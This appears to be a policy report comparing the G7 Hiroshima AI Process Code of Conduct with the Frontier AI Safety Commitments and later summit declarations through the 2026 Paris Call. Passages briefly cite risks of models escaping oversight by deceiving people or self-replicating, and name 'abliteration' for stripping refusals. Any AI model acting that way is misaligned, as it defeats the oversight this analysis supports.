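# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Summit series

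## How the two tracks began and who takes part

The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI summit series are two international efforts that began within months of each other in 2023. Through both, governments ask developers of powerful artificial intelligence to make voluntary safety commitments. The Hiroshima process belongs to the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies whose digital and technology ministers run it. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, with later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Neither has produced binding law. Many of the same governments took part in both from the start, which raises the question of whether the two efforts duplicate or complement each other.

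### The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings and does most to set the agenda. The UK held it in 2021, Germany in 2022, Japan in 2023 and Italy in 2024, followed by Canada and France. Heads of government meet at an annual summit, and ministers hold separate meetings on their own subjects. On AI, ministers and their officials draft texts, then leaders approve them and assign the next task.

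The AI work began at ministerial level, when the G7's digital and tech ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023, with India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests. Their agenda also included cross-border data flows, submarine cables, internet governance and competition, according to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023). ChatGPT had been public for five months. According to the South China Morning Post, the ministers wanted an early assessment of the benefits and problems that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) could bring. They also planned further talks on governance, intellectual property, transparency and disinformation, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure, standards* (2023).

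Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, the leaders turned this into a mandate. In their communiqué of 20 May, reported by RTÉ, they tasked "relevant ministers" with setting up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group. Over the summer the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does much of the G7's analytical work, drafted a report on the risks that most concerned the members, including disinformation, privacy and intellectual property.

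The ministers discussed the report in a one-hour video conference on 7 September, according to the timetable in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In their statement (G7, 2023), they endorsed four items for the leaders: the OECD report, work on principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects. They also outlined ten possible principles. By the end of October there was an eleventh, covering personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had left open in September.

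On 30 October the leaders welcomed two finished documents (G7, 2023). The first, the Guiding Principles, is a short list of eleven principles. The second, the Code of Conduct, is voluntary and sets out in more detail what developers of advanced AI systems should do. The leaders gave examples of "advanced AI systems" but no technical definition. They singled out generative AI and foundation models, which are large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

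They also told the ministers to finish a wider package by the end of the year, and on 1 December the ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It combines the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and joint projects. Its main change, set out in the G7 (2023) ministers' statement, was to extend the eleven principles to all who build, supply or use advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and to add a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about risks.

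The ministers called this the first successful international framework of its kind. That is fair if one counts only texts that pair principles with a code for advanced AI; the OECD had issued general AI principles in 2019, and the Hiroshima drafters built on them. Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, emphasized how quickly the work was done, in seven months. The Government of Japan (2024) conceded in the same account that the drafters had kept some wording abstract so parties with different views could agree.

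The work continued after Japan's presidency ended that month. In the December work plan, the G7 promised outreach to other governments, a public list of organisations that commit to the Code of Conduct, and tools for monitoring them. The last promise led to the Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire, run with the OECD, in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. G7 ministers renewed their support for the process when they met in Verona and Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, according to Arab News' *G-7 ministers vow to promote Hiroshima AI process* (2024). The Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries inside and outside the G7 that back the process, was formed in May 2024. By its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, it had 66 countries and regions, and a parallel "Partners Community" had 38 companies and other organisations, according to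 the group's action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Two days after the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later.

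The summit focused on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, and for narrow systems that could do comparable harm. A model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from people misusing these models or developers losing control of them, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

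The declaration did not bind companies, but the summit also dealt with their safety policies and the testing of their models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published their safety policies on 27 October, shortly before the summit, and participants urged other developers to do the same. On the second day, a smaller group agreed on a plan to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and developers including OpenAI, Mistral AI and xAI. China was not among them. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and commissioned a scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

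South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, with a virtual session for leaders and an in-person one for ministers. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. In an annex, they stated their ambition to link their AI institutes, which led to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts, none of which lists China.

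Chinese firms nevertheless signed the summit's best-known product, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere. The central promise was to publish a safety framework describing how the company will assess and manage severe risks from its frontier models. The framework was due before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each framework was to cover risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

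France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser and participants from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China signed, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and Britain, which hosted the first summit, did not. The US government gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", according to Reuters.

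Both came back for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration appeared a day later than expected, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since published a list of 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

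| Text | Date | Parties | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

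Switzerland will host the next summit, the fifth, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirms. The United Arab Emirates is to host the one after that in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### From safety to adoption

The summit names went from "Safety" to "Seoul", "Action" and "Impact", and the texts also moved away from safety, though later than the names suggest. In Seoul, governments made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety, but the ministers there also wrote the most specific passages on severe risk in the series. They described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or replicating themselves. They planned to work out thresholds for these risks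 with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there, but the only risks they pledged to keep addressing were those to information integrity. Most of the text concerns access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The New Delhi declaration went further and does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". One of its seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures"; the others include skills, economic growth, science and energy efficiency. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

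The hosts also changed what they asked of companies. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are two voluntary pledges. Under the first, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, companies will help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. This may be useful to labour ministries, but it is a different kind of promise from one about when a model is too dangerous to release.

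The host's preferences probably explain the change better than the difficulty of getting more countries to agree. At Seoul, the 28 parties at the ministers' level were far more precise about danger than the eleven at the leaders' level, and the countries at Bletchley warned of catastrophe even with China taking part. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, written just after Bletchley by a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that Britain had considerable freedom to fit the agenda to its national goals and predicted the same for South Korea and France. The later hosts could also draw on concerns raised at Bletchley, where some participants argued that AI's present effects on democracy, human rights and equality were as urgent as any frontier risk, and others pointed to developing countries' lack of access to the technology.

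The Geneva summit may partly return the series to its earlier focus on safety. The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" and prosperity.

### A club and a travelling conference

The G7 chose partners who shared its values. Its ministers wrote of democracies leading the way, and their texts emphasize human rights and the rule of law. A policymaker whom CSIS consulted described the Code of Conduct as a common language for more ambitious proposals later, "starting with likeminded allies and working outward". The Friends Group extends the process to more countries, but its members support a text that others wrote. Britain, by contrast, wanted talks that could include strategic rivals, so it invited China to help agree the first declaration.

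The two tracks differ less in membership when it comes to practical work than in their declarations. The same eleven parties joined the Bletchley plan to test models for national security risks, adopted the Seoul Declaration and set out to link their institutes. They were the whole G7, the EU and three close partners: Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The wider summit membership signed the general statements.

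The tracks differ more clearly in continuity. G7 presidencies also change, each with its own priorities, but the digital ministers remain responsible for the Hiroshima texts, which they promised to review and update, and Japan has continued to sponsor the process. Japan was still convening the Friends Group more than two years after its presidency ended. Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae announced the group's March 2026 meeting in a video message to the New Delhi summit.

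Each summit in the series starts largely afresh. The Swiss government set the direction of the Geneva meeting by itself on 12 August 2026 and estimated its cost at about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Promises made at earlier summits stay with their hosts. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for example, are published on a UK government web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its last recorded update added new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

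## What each text asks of an AI developer

A developer that wants to follow both tracks has two fairly short documents to read. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a preamble and eleven "actions", most of them with several paragraphs of explanation. The UK government's text of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments first lists eight practices that the signatories accept as current best practice, then sets out eight numbered promises under three headings, called "outcomes". The companies promise to manage the risks of their frontier models (I to V), take responsibility for doing so (VI), and be open about it with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

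### Where the overlap comes from

Both documents draw on eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make in July 2023. The companies agreed to test systems before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and help outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The opening list in the Seoul text has these eight items in the same order as the White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. The G7 Code covers them in eight of its eleven actions, in a different order and with far more explanation.

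Some wording also carried over from the American commitments. SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, summarises them as requiring companies to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate" use. Nearly the same phrase appears in the Code's third action and in the Seoul list.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the Commitments, presented them as building on both the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code. The three texts cover much the same practices, and Inflection AI endorsed all three. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the Code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States and listed all eleven actions with the words "we support them all". The company signed the Commitments in Seoul almost seven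 months later.

### The duties side by side

In the table, "list" means the opening list of the Commitments and Roman numerals are its numbered promises.

| Duty | Code of Conduct | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over the life cycle | Action 1: test at several checkpoints, above all before release | I: before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
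| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | Action 1: one method among several, with internal and independent external testing | List: internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
| Help outsiders report flaws | Action 2: for example through bounties or prizes | List |
| Record and report incidents | Actions 2 and 4 | No counterpart |
| Report publicly on models | Action 3: a transparency report for each significant release | List: capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
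| Share information | Action 4: with companies, governments, civil society and academia | List; VII: fuller details for trusted actors |
| Set up internal governance | Action 5: policies, procedures and staff training | VI: roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Secure models | Action 6: physical, cyber and insider threats | List; III: controls for unreleased weights |
| Identify AI-generated content | Action 7: where technically feasible | List: audio and visual content |
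| Research risks and safeguards | Action 8 | List; V |
| Work on the world's greatest challenges | Action 9 | List |
| Support international standards | Action 10: many subjects, including watermarking | V: risk assessment and mitigation |
| Protect data quality, personal data and intellectual property | Action 11 | No counterpart |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | No counterpart | II |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Preamble: a general statement | IV: tied to the thresholds |
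| Publish a safety framework | Action 5: disclose risk policies, with no deadline | Before the Paris summit |
| Explain what part outsiders play | No counterpart | VIII |

The Code gives more detail than the Seoul list on most of the duties they share. Under the Code, transparency reports should include the evaluations a developer ran, the system's limits, its likely effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy, and the results of red-teaming. The Seoul list covers public reporting in a single clause. The Code's provisions on AI-generated content cover more than sound and images, and developers should also consider labels that tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

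The Code's detail does not always make a developer's duties clear. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, researchers and civil society, Howell and Ifayemi (2024) compared the documents that developers would have to produce under eight policy frameworks. They found that the Code gives no guidance on what counts as "meaningful information" in a transparency report, so two developers could publish very different reports and both claim to have followed it. On information sharing, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb warned in *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) that companies would need to observe antitrust safeguards, since many of those exchanging information compete with one another.

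Among the duties the two texts share, risk assessment is the main one to which the Seoul text adds substance. Signatories should consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse and, as appropriate, the results of tests by independent evaluators and their home governments. The Code calls for independent external testing but does not mention government testers.

### Thresholds, refusals and a deadline

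Promises II to IV have no real equivalent in the Code. Under promise II, a company sets its risk thresholds in advance. It can define a threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Whatever the measure, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company should also explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations that would be intolerable.

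Under promise III, the company explains which safeguards it will use to keep risks below the threshold. Under promise IV, it sets out what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. It also promises to continue development and deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

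*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this last clause as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. It is the strongest sentence in either text. But its force depends on a threshold that the company sets for itself, and the opening of the Commitments lets a company's approach "evolve" if it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer under pressure to release a model could therefore raise the threshold. Having to do so publicly would deter it somewhat, but less than a fixed limit would.

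Under the Code's preamble, organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that weaken democratic values, seriously harm people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. This covers more kinds of harm than the Seoul promise, but the Code does not specify when a risk becomes "substantial" or provide a procedure for determining this.

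The two texts also differ on timing. Signatories in Seoul had about nine months to publish a safety framework, and an outsider could check on the deadline whether they had done so. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Code sets no deadlines, although developers are expected to produce a report with every significant release.

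### Data, copyright and standards

Data is the clearest example of a subject that only the Code covers. Under action 11, developers should manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, stop systems from revealing confidential information, and respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. None of this appears in the Commitments, which focus on severe risks from the finished model.

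Action 11 is also among the weakest parts of the Code. Organisations "are encouraged" to take most of these steps. The list of possible measures includes "transparency" and privacy-preserving training but doesn't explain them. Action 11 would be little help to an author who wants to know whether a company used her books. Cleary Gottlieb thought it unclear how firms should comply.

Both texts cover technical standards. The Code gives them their own action, and signatories of the Commitments promise, under V, to contribute to international standards and take them into account. The Seoul promise concerns standards for finding, assessing and reducing risk, while the Code's action also covers standards for watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting.

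### Which systems, which risks and which developers

The Code has no technical definition of the "advanced AI systems" it covers. The Commitments define frontier AI, but only relative to the most advanced models of the day. Howell and Ifayemi noted that neither text sets a numerical threshold for the models it covers, unlike the EU's AI Act, which adds duties once a model's training takes 10^25 computing operations.

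The Bletchley definition of frontier AI included dangerous narrow systems, but the definition in the Commitments covers only general-purpose AI. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses would therefore fall outside the Commitments, however dangerous it was, though the Code's looser wording could include it.

The Code also lists more dangers than the Commitments. Action 1 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harm to health and safety (including interference with critical infrastructure), and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers bias, privacy, disinformation, threats to human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community. The Commitments concern "severe risks" but name no specific hazards, and each company decides which ones belong in its safety framework.

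The Code's requests apply to any developer, including universities, public bodies and civil society groups, whether or not they endorse it. It mostly uses the verb "should", often softened by "as appropriate". In a few places it says that organisations "commit" to something, which is odd because the document has no signatories. In the Commitments, twenty named companies state what they "will" do. A court could enforce neither text as law, but a journalist or a rival can more easily hold Microsoft to a promise it made than accuse a company of breaking a code it never endorsed.

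### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company is a month from releasing a general-purpose model, and its tests suggest that the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The company has signed the Commitments and endorses the Code.

Under the Code, the company should have been looking for this capability. Biological weapons are in the first group of risks under action 1, which includes the possibility that AI lowers the barriers for people outside governments. The company should test in a secure environment, involve independent testers, record what it finds and apply "appropriate mitigation", so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". It might train the model to refuse certain questions, add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and test again. It should also protect the weights from theft and share what it has learned about the dangerous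 capability with other developers and, as appropriate, with public authorities. If it then releases the model, it should publish a transparency report with it. The Code sets no threshold at which the company has to stop, so the company must judge for itself whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable" or, in the preamble's word, "substantial".

Under the Commitments, the company should have written down its threshold for intolerable risk before it saw the test results. Its safety framework might, for instance, set that threshold at a model that would let a person with basic training in biology do work that would otherwise need a specialist. The company compares the results with the threshold and applies the safeguards it described in advance. It can release the model on schedule if it concludes that the safeguards bring the risk below the threshold. Otherwise, it has promised not to release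 the model and, in the extreme case, to stop developing it.

The Code sets out what the company should look for, and the Commitments call for it to decide in advance what it will do. A signatory following only the Commitments could write a safety framework without mentioning biology. The Commitments handle publication more carefully than the Code, which has only general qualifications, such as sharing information "responsibly". Under promise VII, the company can withhold details that would increase the risk, such as the questions that produced the most dangerous answers, and share them privately with its home government or other trusted parties.

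Both texts leave much open. The company sets the threshold, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while each followed its own framework. Governments at Seoul intended to reduce this problem by developing shared thresholds, and the UK government cited models that help with biological and chemical weapons as an example, but the Paris statement contained no shared thresholds.

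Neither text gives anyone the job of checking what developers do. Independent testers may have a role, but the company chooses them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Promise VIII only requires the company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. The company does not have to notify a government before releasing a model or wait for an answer. Neither text has a rule on publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download and alter the model and could let users remove the safeguards on which the decision to release it depended. A later promise, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), goes further on checking. In it, a group of governments and companies accepted standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation.

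### How much of this is duplication

Companies had some reason to find the lists repetitive. In the UK government's press release for the Commitments, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". The eight practices that came from the White House are clearly repeated, but the repetition adds fairly little work, because a company that has tested its model and secured its weights can count that work under both texts.

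How much one text adds depends on which a company adopts first. A company that has signed the Commitments and then adopts the Code will find only one of the eleven actions entirely new, the one on data. The other ten will be familiar at least in outline, but the details will add work, especially on incidents, transparency reports and harms to society. A company that starts with the Code and then signs the Commitments has to choose a limit, publish it and promise to obey it, which none of the eleven actions requires. The two texts therefore overlap much more in their headings than in their most demanding promises.

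The texts do not contradict each other either. Howell and Ifayemi concluded in 2024 that the documentation rules they studied were "not in conflict just yet", partly because most contained so little detail. They urged the G7 to develop the Code further, with more on thresholds, the relevant risks and the content of reports. They mainly meant thresholds for deciding which models need extra rules, not for how much risk is too much, but a revision could have covered both. The G7 had left room for one by describing the Code as a "living document". The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), has entries up to spring 2026 that include new tools for reporting on the Code but no new version of it.

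## How governments have linked the two tracks

Governments linked the two tracks in writing before the first summit opened. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the Code of Conduct and ended by looking forward to the British summit two days later. This was a courtesy to a fellow member, and they did not explain how the two efforts would fit together. Later declarations make this clearer, though several mention only one track or neither.

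### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. Its signatories agreed only that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" could be relevant, without naming any. China was one of the signatories and would probably have found a G7 code harder to accept than this general wording.

Britain was more specific in the Chair's Summary, which it issued in its own name. It recorded that it and other countries welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code. Participants at Bletchley expected the two texts to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI" and wanted to build on them. The summary also praises the OECD's AI principles and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, so the G7 texts were not the only starting point.

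At Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments mentioned both the Code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in one declaration. The third paragraph, in the Australian government's copy, opens with the need for "interoperability" between AI governance frameworks, which roughly means that a company should be able to reuse work it did under one set of rules to comply with another. The leaders then promised to keep supporting efforts to put the Code into practice. They only "note" the Commitments, in a clause about the particular responsibility of frontier developers.

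In diplomatic drafting, "noting" a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The Seoul leaders therefore gave the G7's Code stronger support than the Commitments, their own summit's best-known product. One likely reason is that eight of the eleven parties were the G7 countries and the EU, which had produced the Code. Companies had made the Commitments, and most of them had yet to write the safety frameworks they were promising. Endorsing those promises might have seemed like approving the frameworks in advance.

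The leaders also acknowledged the Hiroshima Friends Group, then less than three weeks old, as part of a plan to work with the UN, the G7, the OECD and other bodies. A larger group of ministers met the next day. In their statement, they mentioned neither the Code nor the Commitments, although their passages on thresholds come closest to what the companies had promised.

Companies made the link more directly. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), fourteen firms recognised the Code, the Commitments and a UN resolution on AI, and promised to work "in line with these initiatives". Cisco joined them that August. Eight of the fifteen had also signed the Commitments. The pledge brought a much weaker form of the Commitments, with no thresholds or deadline, to the other seven, including Adobe, Salesforce and four Korean companies. Under the pledge, companies would monitor incidents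 and work on watermarks for AI-generated content, as in the Code. They would also consider the results of tests by their own governments' AI institutes, as in the Commitments.

### Paris and New Delhi

The link weakened at the next two summits. The Paris statement of February 2025 includes the Hiroshima process in a long list of existing initiatives, along with UN resolutions, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the OECD, but does not name the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to align governance efforts and avoid duplication, but this promise concerned the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel on AI. They did not explain how the G7 and the summits should divide the work.

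The New Delhi Declaration does not name the Commitments either. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI, titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). "Chakras" was the organisers' word for the declaration's seven themes.

By early 2026, the summit series had almost stopped mentioning the most demanding promise companies had made at one of its meetings. The G7 and France, which held the G7 presidency that year, made the next attempts to connect the two tracks.

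### The International Network as a link

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. The invited countries included India, host of the latest summit, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In their declaration, the ministers commended the revised Reporting Framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to risk assessment closer together. They did not mention the Seoul Commitments or any of the AI summits, but they promised talks that would include the OECD and members of the International Network on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare.

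This brought an offshoot of the Seoul summit into the G7's own work. In the statement of intent behind the Network, the eleven parties had planned to make their technical methods compatible. Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and building tests and data sets together. Governments also hoped the work would lead to international standards.

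The Network could help with a weakness of both tracks, which leave tests and thresholds to each developer. One company might test a model's knowledge of biology with exam questions and another with volunteers in a laboratory. If both report a low risk, an outsider can't tell whether they mean the same thing. A common test would make the reports under the Code more informative and give the thresholds in safety frameworks a shared scale. The institutes in the Network are better placed than the ministers to design such a test, because testing models is their job. But the ministers promised only "discussions", and no company has to use any resulting method.

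The ministers discussed frontier safety in more depth when they met online on 20 October. France issued a chair's statement, which is the host's account of the meeting and commits the other members less than a joint declaration would. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, covers the statement, drawing on a provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry. The ministers discussed cyberattacks, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. They also considered what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, and agreed that G7 members needed a more consistent way to share information about risks and incidents.

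They preferred to use existing work for this. The statement lists the International Network and the Reporting Framework as useful resources, alongside the OECD's working party on AI governance and standards bodies such as ISO. The summit series' main product on testing and the Hiroshima process's main product on disclosure now appear together as parts of the same job. The statement does not specify who would combine them or how.

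The ministers discussed creating a dedicated high-level group but did not set one up. It would coordinate the G7's own overlapping forums, especially in a serious, fast-moving incident. A footnote lists four of these forums: the digital ministers' working group, a group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a foreign-policy group on cyber issues. The work had spread partly because the G7 leaders, at their June summit in Evian, asked financial officials and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported.

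Canada had wanted something more ambitious. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The group the ministers discussed a month later would coordinate officials rather than evaluate models.

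### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought political leaders, AI executives and researchers together at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which draws on both tracks, although the meeting itself belonged to neither. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Commitments with laying "the groundwork for concrete cooperation". They also credit the G7's AI meeting at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

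The last of these is probably the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September. If so, France credited a text it had not signed, judging by Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) groups its promises under three headings. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", based on existing ones. It would cover loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The signatories expect the International Network to help make test results comparable. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include tests and red-teaming methods.

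Under the second heading, responsibility, developers accepted national safety standards and promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut a model down while it is under their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, a danger that is greatest when anyone can download the weights. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

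Under the third heading, the parties will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and work towards common categories for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agreed only to explore whether all this needs a new mechanism.

Much of this was already in the earlier texts. Both include public reporting on capabilities and limits, and the Code also includes incident reporting. The shutdown promise and the protection for whistleblowers add something new. But the Paris Call leaves out the most distinctive part of each predecessor. It has no equivalent of the Code's action on personal data and copyright. It also omits the Seoul promise to set thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them, so a company could build a reliable shutdown mechanism without ever saying when it would use it.

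By 10 November, the Dutch list had nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had also signed the Seoul Commitments. A list from the Prime Minister of Canada, dated the day before, had six countries but included a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society groups. The Dutch and French versions also call for urgent results on "verification", a word the Canadian version omits.

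The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Italy and the EU are also missing from the Dutch list, so only half of the G7's eight participants had signed by then. Britain is on the list, although it had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement the year before.

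Stanciuc reported that CeSIA considered the declaration weak, and also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. The text largely supports CeSIA's judgment. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now allows little outside testing could argue that it already complies. The strongest commitment is to "strict compliance" with national safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities. This could matter a great deal in a country that has such standards, but elsewhere developers would have nothing to comply with until the government wrote some. The Call sets no deadline for the common framework and assigns nobody to draft it.

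### Do the forums repeat each other?

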